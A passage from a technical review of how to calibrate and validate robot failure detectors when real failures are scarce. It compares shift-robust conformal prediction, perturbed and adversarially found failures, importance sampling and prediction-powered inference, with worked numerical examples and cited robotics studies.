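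The formula is safe even in this case if it is applied strictly. As w(x) grows without limit, the left-hand side approaches 1, so no threshold satisfies the condition and the detector has to raise an alarm on every run. But a fitted classifier usually gives finite ratios, and analysts may cap the largest ones so that a few examples don't dominate. The calculation can then return an ordinary-looking threshold whose bound doesn't hold.

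### Allowing for every distribution within a radius

Someone who doesn't know how real failures differ from staged ones may still be willing to assume that the difference is limited. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the gap between simulation and reality as an example of why calibration data may not be exchangeable with deployment data. Shift-robust conformal prediction allows for such a difference by lowering the alarm threshold enough to cover every distribution within a chosen distance ε of the staged one.

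The distance is an f-divergence, which is the average of f(w(x)) over the staged failures. Here w is the density ratio from the previous method and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use the method to predict during a run whether a robot will meet a formally specified requirement. They calibrate the error of that prediction, but their adjusted quantile carries over to missed failures. Let β′ be the staged miss rate that could rise to β, and no higher, under a distribution at distance ε. The threshold is then the k-th lowest of n staged scores, with

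k = whole part of β′(n + 1).

For total variation, β′ is β − ε, the same tightening that a known score gap requires. For chi-squared, β′ is the solution of

β′ + √(εβ′(1 − β′)) = β.

Zhao and colleagues show that with total variation, no amount of calibration data gives a finite bound once ε reaches the target error, so a failure detector would have to raise an alarm on every run. Chi-squared divergence has no such limit, because the second term shrinks along with β′. In the misalignment example, the real and staged mixes of causes are 0.86 apart in total variation, so no finite bound exists for a 5% target. Their chi-squared divergence is about 15, which gives a β′ of about 0.017%. Calibration then needs about 6,000 staged failures, which a simulator could supply. But the lowest of the 6,000 scores would set the threshold, and the detector might raise false alarms constantly.

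Chi-squared avoids the limit only by making the strong assumption that every mode of real failure appears in the staged set. If a mode is missing, w is infinite for real failures of that mode, and no finite radius covers the real distribution. Total variation can accommodate missing modes, but if they make up a share u of real failures, the distance between real and staged failures is at least u, unless the detector happens to score them like the staged ones. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rules out missing modes with a definition that requires any event with zero probability under the calibration distribution to have zero probability in deployment.

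The user chooses ε, and neither study shows how to choose it without deployment data. The 2023 experiment uses a simulated robot arm that picks up a 3-centimetre cube, presents it to a human inspector and puts it down. Both distributions come from the simulator. In one, each horizontal coordinate of the cube's starting position varies between 40 and 60 centimetres, and in the other between 41 and 61. The researchers excluded unsuccessful grasps, so the experiment omits one of the most common ways such a task fails.

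To find ε, they took 800 runs from each distribution, estimated the densities of the scores and calculated the total variation distance, which was 0.051 for their most direct method. They explain that they made this estimate only to validate the algorithm, and in practice ε can serve as a "tuning parameter". The 2025 study extends the method to simulated drone swarms, with a reference speed of 6 in calibration and 5.9 in testing. It again estimates the distance from runs at both speeds.

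An operator with 800 real failures could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need this procedure. Without them, the radius is a guess.

It is more honest to use ε to report how much shift a threshold could tolerate. If a detector misses 1% of staged failures, it will miss at most 5% of real ones as long as the total variation distance between the staged and real score distributions is at most 0.04. Others can then judge whether the actual shift is likely to fall within that margin. The margin would have been too small for FoMo-FD's wrist camera, for example.

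### Calibrating on perturbed runs

Researchers can try to make staged runs resemble deployment from the start, rather than correct them afterwards. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE, the detector that reads a VLA's internal activations. They added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions, then ran the unchanged policy in these conditions. This produced successes as well as induced failures. They combined these runs with the ordinary ones to train and calibrate the detector.

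As in SAFE, only the successful runs set the threshold, which depends on the accepted false alarm rate, α. For the VLA π₀ on a real arm, the calibration data contained 14 ordinary successes and 9 perturbed ones.

The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the conditions of familiar tasks, with 2,406 runs for each policy. The hardware tests introduced new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives averages over nine values of α from 10% to 90%:

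| Policy and setting | SAFE | Perturbed runs in calibration only | Perturbed runs in training and calibration | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, hardware | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, hardware | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Changing only the calibration runs raised F1 by at most 0.04. It had a clearer effect on the trade-off between catching failures and raising false alarms as α varied. The area under the trade-off curve increased in all four settings, and each increase was statistically significant. Also using perturbed runs in training raised F1 further, most of all on hardware.

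With π₀ on hardware, however, every version had a lower F1 than raising an alarm on every run, at every α tested. This suggests that the detector missed many failures, although constant alarms are useless in practice and F1 penalises them only lightly when failures are common. At α = 10%, the full method had an F1 of 0.30. Unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones, it missed at least 59% of failures on average. Under the same assumption, SAFE missed at least 77%.

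The researchers also tried changing the lighting and tabletop texture, and phrasing instructions in the passive voice or with a negation. Pooling these generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and paraphrases, except for the area under the curve for π₀. A wider range of staged conditions therefore does not necessarily match deployment better.

In another experiment, they trained the detector entirely on simulated runs and calibrated its threshold with perturbed runs on the real arm. It reached an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs.

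SAFECAST doesn't bound the miss rate in any of these settings. The chosen α limits only false alarms, and only if future successes are exchangeable with those used for calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding perturbed runs does not restore this guarantee under arbitrary shifts. Their data would also allow calibration on failures, since the hardware calibration runs for π₀ include 49 failures (28 ordinary and 21 perturbed), and a 5% miss-rate target requires only 19. The resulting bound would apply to failures from that mixture of conditions, and would hold in a different workplace only if the policy's failures there had similar scores.

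## Are adversarially found failures a cautious substitute?

An engineer could try to make staged failures harder to detect than real ones, rather than making them resemble real ones. A threshold low enough to catch the staged failures would then catch the real ones too, whatever their causes and proportions, but it would also raise more false alarms. Adversarial failures, which are found by searching for conditions that make the policy fail, may not suit this purpose. Most such searches aim to defeat the policy rather than the detector, and the failures they find may be very easy to detect.

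### The one-sided condition

Let F_a(t) be the share of adversarial failures that score below t, and F_r(t) the share of real failures that do. Suppose that for every t up to some limit c,

F_r(t) ≤ F_a(t).

Now take n adversarial failures from independent searches, and set the threshold T at the k-th lowest of their scores, or at c if c is lower. The detector misses a real failure with probability F_r(T), which the condition keeps at or below F_a(T). By the rank argument, F_a(T) is at most k/(n + 1) on average over calibration sets, so

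P(miss a real failure) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ β.

Unlike the two-sided bound, this one has no added term for the score gap. The two distributions can differ in any way above c, because no threshold lies there.

Suppose that adversarial failures have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, real failures between 0.3 and 1.0, and successes between 0 and 0.4. The lowest of 19 adversarial scores is 0.22 on average, and a detector with that threshold catches every real failure. The gap between the adversarial and real failure score distributions is 0.57, so the two-sided bound guarantees only a miss rate below 62%. However, 45% of successes score above 0.22 and set off false alarms. With 19 real failures instead, the threshold would average about 0.34 and the false alarm rate about 16%.

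### How the searches work

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to aircraft. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as how the pilots manoeuvre. At each step, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty based on how far the run was from failure. The bonus makes failure the first priority. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the program has found a failure, it can increase its total reward only by finding a more probable route to failure.

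Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran 100 searches from randomly drawn encounters, and in 18 of them the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot takes to react.

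Separate searches like these suit the rank argument, although 18 failures are one too few for a 5% target. Successive failures from a single search are less suitable because each depends on the ones before. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the method tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, along with failures that no driver could have avoided.

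Searches for failures in robot manipulation usually aim to find many failures rather than the most likely ones. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) vary which object a simulated robot has to pick up and where it lies. After each run, they retrain a model that predicts failure from the scene, then choose a next scene that is likely to cause failure, according to the model, and very different from those already tried. One VLA, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 64.4% of scenes from a baseline method and 34.7% of those from the search.

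In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for object shapes that make a robot's policy fail more often. A person or a vision-language model picks points on a 3D model of an object, such as a USB plug. A program shifts these points, bends the rest of the surface to follow, and measures how often the unchanged policy succeeds with the new shape. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, alters them at random and repeats the test.

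### Defeating the policy or evading the detector

None of these searches uses a failure detector's score, so they don't favour failures that are hard to detect. A shape that makes a gripper drop the object every time counts as a success in Goel and colleagues' search, but a detector may easily notice a dropped object. Calibrating on easily detected failures would set the threshold too high.

The choice of objective still matters. Lee and colleagues contrast their method, adaptive stress testing, with falsification, which favours severe failures because it looks for the run that violates a safety requirement by the widest margin. Adaptive stress testing favours ordinary disturbances, so its runs may look familiar to a detector that flags unfamiliar observations. But the method ignores how severe a failure is, so the outcome can still be conspicuous. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*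 (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that the most likely failure sets an upper bound on the likelihood of all others. That bound does not limit how low the other failures can score.

*Predictive Red Teaming* may even select failures that are easy to detect. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to edit photographs of a robot's workspace, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person. They then measure how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image lies from its representations of ordinary images. An image counts as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a threshold, and the predicted success rate is the share of images that are not anomalies. The method therefore ranks the conditions with the largest share of anomalies as the most dangerous. A detector based on a similar distance would probably catch failures in those conditions easily,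 but the calibration set would lack failures in familiar-looking scenes.

### Searching against the detector

A search for failures that make calibration cautious has to lower the detector's score as well as make the policy fail. One version of Lee and colleagues' method could serve as a model. It runs two collision-avoidance systems through the same encounter and rewards the search program when one fails and the other does not. An engineer could replace the second system with the failure detector, then reward the program when the robot fails and subtract a penalty that grows with the run's highest failure score.

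If this search worked perfectly, every repetition would end at the lowest-scoring failure available. All the calibration scores would then be equal, and the threshold would be that score whatever the values of n and β. The detector would catch every failure the search could have produced, but the operator could no longer use β to accept a few misses in return for fewer false alarms.

The lowest-scoring failure might also come from an absurd scene, such as one where a box hides the gripper from the camera and the detector therefore gives the failure a low score. If that failure scored 0.05 in the earlier example, the detector would still catch every real failure, but it would also raise alarms on 87.5% of successes.

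Limiting the search to plausible scenes helps, but someone has to set the limit. Goel and colleagues tested a cap on how far the chosen points could move on average. Compared with the original objects, success rates in simulated grasping fell by 58% with the cap and by 76% without it, so small changes of shape were enough to cause many failures. A tight cap could exclude shapes that occur in use, while a loose one allows shapes that never occur.

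Using a probability model does not guarantee plausible failures either. Adaptive stress testing maximises likelihood, yet Lee and colleagues judged one encounter it found very unlikely in real operations, because one aircraft was turning unusually fast while the other descended steeply. In other encounters, the pilot first steered against the instruction, which pilots do not normally do. The search could use these manoeuvres because the statistical model of pilot behaviour allowed them.

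### What hardware tests have checked

Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would reduce success more than having a person stand nearby. In the trials, the new table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%. When the researchers used photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited images, the errors were 20 and 21 points. This suggests that unrealistic editing was probably not the main problem, although they had only a fifth as many photographs as edited images.

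These trials tested the accuracy of predicted success rates, not how often a detector misses failures. The method analyses only the first image of each run and does not simulate the rest of the run, so it produces no failed runs for a detector to score.

Later work from the same company does produce whole runs. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) let policies act inside a video world model with four camera views, added hazards to the scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it obeyed an instruction to close a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. A real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways with real props.

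The researchers give these as examples and don't report how many simulated hazards they tried to reproduce. In more than 1,600 real trials of ordinary and altered tasks, the video model ranked policies well but underestimated their success rates, so some of its failures would not have happened on hardware. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and artefacts like this could raise the failure scores and therefore the threshold.

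Goel and colleagues did the most to reproduce adversarial failures physically. They 3D-printed two of the altered USB plugs and tried to insert each one 40 times. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55% with the altered ones, close to the simulated 25% and 45%. In 20 trials each, an altered mustard bottle cut grasping success from 80% to 30%, and an altered screwdriver cut it from 90% to 35%.

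The two plugs produced 49 failures in 80 attempts, whereas the original plug would have needed about 490 attempts to produce as many. But all 49 come from two shapes, and Goel and colleagues did not test whether a failure detector scores them lower than natural insertion failures, as the one-sided condition requires. They also caution that such close agreement with simulation may not extend to other tasks and objects.

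### Why only real failures can confirm the condition

We can learn F_a from adversarial failures, but the condition also depends on F_r, the distribution of real failures' scores. However low the adversarial failures score, some kind of real failure could score lower.

A search can only vary what its designers let it vary. Goel and colleagues change an object's shape, so their search cannot find a failure caused by a loose cable. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that editing images cannot reveal the effect of an invisible change, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Even for failures within the search space, the simulated score may be wrong, because the detector may react differently to real images and forces.

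A few real failures can refute the condition. Suppose a threshold misses 5% of a large set of adversarial failures. If the condition holds, it misses at most 5% of real ones, and the chance of missing two or more out of five is at most about 2%. Two misses in five would be strong evidence against the condition. Catching all five would be only weak evidence for it, because a threshold that misses 30% of real failures would still catch all five about one time in six. Confirming the 5% limit would still take 59 real failures, which is enough to calibrate the threshold directly.

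### Weighting failures back to their natural frequency

Importance sampling uses a search for a different purpose. It produces failures often, then corrects for how often it produced them. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used it to estimate how likely a self-driving system is to have an accident on a motorway. From recordings of traffic they learned a natural distribution of scenarios, p₀. They then drew scenarios from another distribution, p_θ, and repeatedly shifted it towards the ones that came closest to a collision. With N scenarios x₁, …, x_N from the final p_θ, the estimated failure probability is

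(1/N) Σ [p₀(xᵢ)/p_θ(xᵢ)] · 1{run i fails},

where the last factor is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot's gripper pad is worn in 0.1% of natural scenes, and the policy fails in 90% of those scenes and in no others. The failure probability is 0.09%, so ordinary simulation needs about 21,000 runs to yield 19 failures. If the engineer makes the pad worn in half of 2,000 runs, about 900 fail. Worn pads are 500 times as common in these runs as in natural scenes, so each failure counts as 1/500, and the estimated failure probability is 900 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.09%. O'Kelly and colleagues produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events in their motorway tests as ordinary simulation did.

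The same weights give the detector's miss rate, which is the weighted number of failures without an alarm divided by the weighted number of all failures. The failures no longer have to be harder to detect than natural ones, because the weights correct their proportions, much as density-ratio weights do in calibration. The ideal p_θ would be the natural distribution restricted to scenarios that end in failure, so its failures would be natural failures of the simulated system, produced much faster.

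The estimate of the failure probability is unbiased only if p_θ can produce every scenario in which the system might naturally fail. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states this requirement in terms of matching supports. A search that settles on one kind of failure is therefore a poor basis for the estimate. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a single solution can be enough to maximise a reward, whereas estimating a probability often requires sampling from several separate groups of failures. Adaptive stress testing returns the best run it finds rather than a random draw from a known p_θ, so its failures cannot be weighted correctly.

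The result also applies only to the assumed p₀. If the gripper pad is actually worn in 1% of scenes, the true failure probability is 0.9%, ten times the estimate, and the 2,000 runs would not reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues say that the probability is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" can be estimated.

A weighted estimate also applies only to the simulator used, because weighting can't correct for differences between simulators. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that one version of GR00T N1.6 performed almost perfectly in one simulator and failed completely in another. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find failures in a simple simulator first to save computing time, but then have to adapt them to a more detailed one.

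### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, October 2026) shows how much detection can vary even when the disturbances are created by the same method. It compares a simulated chemical plant with a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation from each to imitate cyberattacks, for instance by making a sensor drift. Nine kinds of disturbance were possible on the real loop and seven on the simulator. He scaled their size to the range of each instrument. The results below are for the second of four severity levels, where values stay within the permitted range but often leave the range of normal operation.

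Eleven detectors learned from unaltered recordings of each process. Blakely allowed each a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, this means about three false alarms a day. The table gives the share of disturbed moments that the best detector of each type flagged, first on the simulator and then on the real loop:

| Disturbance | Classical statistics | Neural networks | Dependencies between sensors | Causal models |
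|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Small changes imitating an operator | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| Linked sensors shifted together | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
| Noisier, less precise sensors | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
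| Drifting sensors with dropouts | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With replay excluded, detection was lower on the real loop than in the simulator in 15 of 24 comparisons, equal in 7 and higher in 2. Someone who relied on the simulator would usually have underestimated how much these detectors miss. The ranking of the detectors was somewhat more consistent between the two, but about 22% of pairs still switched order at this false alarm rate.

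The study can't show that simulation caused the drop, because the two processes also differ in equipment and in number of instruments (53 and 143). It also doesn't compare staged faults with natural ones, since every disturbance is an edit to a recording. The figures measure the share of moments flagged, so a detector that flags 10% of the moments in a disturbance may still detect it.

Blakely calls the disturbances adversarial because they imitate an attacker, but he did not optimise them against any detector. He notes that an attacker who could test a detector, or keep its score below the threshold, would be a stronger threat. His results therefore don't test the cautious kind of search, but they suggest two difficulties with it.

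One problem is that a disturbance can be hard for one detector and easy for another, as in the surgical study. When a sensor froze at an abnormal value, a detector based on sensor levels separated the disturbed moments from normal ones perfectly. Another, based on how fast readings change, did worse than chance, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a working sensor's. A set of adversarial failures that is cautious for one detector may therefore not be cautious for the next, and researchers would have to repeat the search for each.

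The last row of the table shows the other difficulty. Replayed readings are recordings of normal operation, and no type of detector flagged them at this false alarm rate. A search for ways to lower the detector's score would probably find something similar if its rules allowed it. Most of these detectors could catch replayed readings only with a threshold so low that they would also raise alarms during much of normal operation.

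## Can a few real trials correct a miss rate estimated in simulation?

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real measurements. For robots, it averages the outcomes of many simulated runs and uses a few real trials to correct the simulator's average error. Estimating a policy's average performance this way takes somewhat fewer hardware trials. The method helps much less with a detector's miss rate, because a few dozen real trials contain hardly any missed failures. Its estimates are also wrong if the simulated scenes are staged.

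### How the correction works

In a paired trial, the policy runs once on hardware and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. Let Y be the real outcome and f the simulated one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The average of Y − f over n paired trials is the rectifier. With N more scenes that run only in simulation, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose 12% of 1,000 simulated runs fail. In 60 paired trials, the real robot fails nine times (15%) and its simulated copy six times (10%). The simulator underestimates the failure rate by 5 percentage points in these trials, and adding that to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

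The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the first term has mean E[f] and the rectifier has mean E[Y] − E[f], which add up to E[Y]. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) gives the condition for this result, which is that the extra inputs must have the same distribution as the paired ones.

A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise instead. For independent scenes,

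variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

More simulation reduces only the first term. The second depends on how much the simulator's error varies from scene to scene, because the rectifier removes any constant error exactly. For a given simulator, only more paired trials can reduce this second term. Simulation is worth adding only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), the variance of the real outcomes.

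### What SureSim saved on hardware

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. The simulation-only scenes used other objects from an existing library. They tested two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on objects other than the tomato. The other was the VLA π₀, fine-tuned on seven objects. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

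The researchers used 60 paired trials in each analysis and repeated it on 100 random draws from their recordings. They computed 90% confidence intervals that are valid at any sample size. For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated scenes reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. Width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so matching this with hardware alone would have taken about 82 trials. Each trial of this policy was the average of five robot runs with one object, so 60 trials required 300 runs.

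| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

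Judging by the variances alone, unlimited simulation would give savings of 48% for the tomato policy and 35% for π₀ with four positions. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the interval is guaranteed to be valid with only 60 trials. To test how much more simulation could help, Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated scenes until they had 50,000. SureSim's intervals stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 because the rectifier's uncertainty limits how narrow they can get.

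In the last row, the researchers left out the hardest starting position. π₀ then succeeded almost every time, and the simulator could not predict which few runs would fail. The difference between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so adding simulation could only make the estimate worse. Of the three cases, this one most resembles a policy that is ready to deploy, so it is the most relevant to failure detection.

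Some of the mismatch comes from chance rather than bad physics. Two real runs from the same starting position can end differently because of small changes in lighting or placement. The researchers reduced the effect of chance by using the same random seeds on hardware and in simulation, and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

### Giving the simulator less weight

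A natural refinement is to multiply the simulated outcomes by a weight λ in both terms:

(λ/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ).

With λ = 0 the simulator has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is the original estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to human ratings of text, notes that the result is unbiased for any fixed λ. With unlimited simulation and the best λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, so in theory adding simulation never increases it.

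Statisticians call this technique control variates. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The correlations between simulated and real results exceeded 0.9. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, however, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs lowered the variance by only 0.3%. Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only 6%, because the 50 paired trials used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

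Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so analysts have to estimate it from the paired trials. If they reuse those trials to estimate the miss rate, they can underestimate the error of that estimate. Badithela and colleagues tested control variates using one simulator in place of reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. As they added simulated runs, the intervals contained the true mean less often than they should have. The same happened on artificial data with a known mean, mostly in the cases where control variates gave narrower intervals than SureSim. These intervals rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which is valid only if the variance is not underestimated.

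In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when estimating λ from the data does more harm than good. For normally distributed outcomes and unlimited predictions, the tuned estimate beats the real data alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real measurements and 0.13 for 60. A safer version splits the measurements in half and uses each half to choose λ for the other, which raises those thresholds to 0.35 and 0.19. In a test on protein data, where predictions and real labels had a correlation of 0.81, the split version still needed at least 20 labels to be worthwhile. With 20 labels, the unsplit version's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the real labels alone.

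### From average performance to a miss rate

SureSim and Sim2Val both estimate averages over all runs, but a miss rate is an average over failed runs only. The following adaptation is derived from their formulas and is not a published result.

Let F be 1 if a run fails and M be 1 if it fails without an alarm. Then

miss rate = P(failure and no alarm) / P(failure) = E[M]/E[F].

If the detector monitors both runs of every paired trial, each part of this ratio can have its own rectifier. A guaranteed limit on the miss rate then needs an upper bound on E[M] and a lower bound on E[F]. For 95% confidence in the ratio, each bound must hold with 97.5% confidence.

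Suppose the policy fails in 5% of runs and the detector misses 10% of those failures, so 0.5% of runs contain a missed failure. On average, 60 real trials then contain three failures and 0.3 misses, and there is a 74% chance that they contain no misses. If three trials fail and the detector catches all three, the real trials alone show that missed failures occur in at most 6.0% of runs and failures in at least 1.0%. Dividing the first bound by the second gives an upper bound on the miss rate far above 100%, which is uninformative. Using only the three failures gives a better upper bound, but it is still 63%.

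Tuning λ makes matters worse when the paired trials contain no real miss. M is then 0 in every paired trial, so its estimated covariance with the simulated outcome is zero, and so is the tuned λ for E[M]. The simulator's results therefore have no effect on the estimate. The estimated miss rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives it a margin of error of zero.

Even a simulator that matches every real trial can't make up for a lack of real misses. If the real and simulated outcomes agree in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of scenes, at 95% confidence. All of those disagreements could be real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce, and 4.9% is about ten times the 0.5% miss rate the operator is trying to measure.

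It is possible to avoid bounding the two parts separately. The miss rate is at most β exactly when E[M − βF] is at most zero, and this is a single average to which the method applies directly. Suppose that unlimited simulation gives the correct 5% and 0.5%, and that all n paired trials agree. At 95% confidence, disagreements can then add at most about 3/n to this average, so the miss rate is at most about

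(0.005 + 3/n) / 0.05.

With 60 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate exceeds 100%. Lowering it to 15% takes about 1,200 paired trials, which would contain about 60 real failures, six of them missed. Those counts alone would put the limit at 19%, so even a flawless simulator would lower it by only about 4 points.

With a realistic simulator, the gain may disappear. If missed failures are equally common on hardware and in simulation, Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y) only when more than half of the real misses occur in scenes where the simulated run is also a miss. Beyond matching the overall miss rate, the simulator would have to reproduce both the failure and the detector's failure to flag it in the same scenes.

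Partial credit doesn't help estimate a miss rate either, because a miss is binary. But SureSim does benefit from continuous scores where they are available, and according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference between policies that takes 80 trials to establish from success or failure alone can take 18 with a continuous score.

### Why staged scenes break the correction

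An engineer might try to get more failures out of each simulated run by staging them. But if the paired scenes come from ordinary use and the extra simulated ones are staged, the estimate averages

E_staged[f] + E_use[Y] − E_use[f] = E_use[Y] + (E_staged[f] − E_use[f]).

The term in brackets is the bias, which is the difference between the average simulated outcomes in staged and ordinary scenes. The rectifier can't remove this bias because it compares each scene with its own simulated copy, not staged scenes with ordinary ones.

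The bias can be large. In the earlier misalignment example, the detector misses 28% of failures in ordinary use, where 1.09% of runs fail, but only 3.5% in the staged set, where 47.5% fail. If the simulator is perfect, every paired trial agrees, both rectifiers are exactly zero, and the corrected miss rate is still 3.5%. More paired trials would only make the engineer more confident in this wrong answer. Staging the paired trials would not help either, because the method would correctly estimate the miss rate on staged failures, which is also 3.5%.

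Smaller shifts can occur without staging. In SureSim's test of π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the library objects. The basic formula therefore lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.777. Some of the difference may be chance. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects with no counterpart among the real ones, and they report that the two sets of simulated scores look similar overall. But they acknowledge that the method assumes both sets of objects come from the same distribution, and that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

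This kind of bias is easy to look for because the comparison needs only simulated outcomes. If the paired scenes fail in about 1% of simulated runs and the extra scenes in 47.5%, the two sets clearly differ. Importance weights can correct for the difference if the engineer knows what the weights should be. The paired trials can be unrepresentative too. Luo, Yang and colleagues point out that real test data often over-represent "interesting" or safety-critical situations, which violates their own method's assumption.

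Staged failures can still be used to train the predictor in this framework. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) separates the data that train a predictor from the data that enter the estimate. The training data can come from anywhere, including simulators and older policies, but both averages in the estimate must come from the conditions of use. Any bias the predictor picked up in training then cancels, as long as its training data did not include the real outcomes used to correct it.

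Researchers tried this with a real arm that stacks one block on another. A small network learned to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. It trained first on 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, then on 100 real runs. To get more scenes from the conditions of use, the researchers arranged the blocks 200 more times and photographed them without running the robot. The method reduced the variance of the estimated success rate in every configuration tested. In a driving study, records from five earlier versions of a policy helped cut the variance for the newest version by 38%.

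A predictor trained on staged failures could be used in the same way for missed failures. Simulated and real scenes would not have to be paired, but the correction would still depend on the few misses in the real runs.

### Predicting labels for logged runs

A deployed robot produces many real runs, and the detector can score their recordings afterwards, but the recordings don't come with labels showing which runs failed. A model can predict these labels from video, and people can check its predictions on a random subset. The estimate has the same form as before, with predicted labels in place of simulated outcomes. It needs no simulator or staged failures, and if the logs are representative, every run comes from the conditions of use. Semi-supervised risk control applies a similar correction to choose a threshold instead of checking one.

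The same labels can be used both to train the model and to correct its estimates. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labelled examples into, say, ten groups and train ten models, each on all but one group. They compute the correction from each model's errors on the group it was not trained on, which keeps the estimate of an average unbiased. For estimates of deforestation in the Amazon, this gave narrower confidence intervals than field observations alone. Robot researchers have begun to build suitable predictors. *VLAConf* (2026), for example, uses a small set of runs with known outcomes to turn a score computed from a VLA's internal representations into a probability of success.

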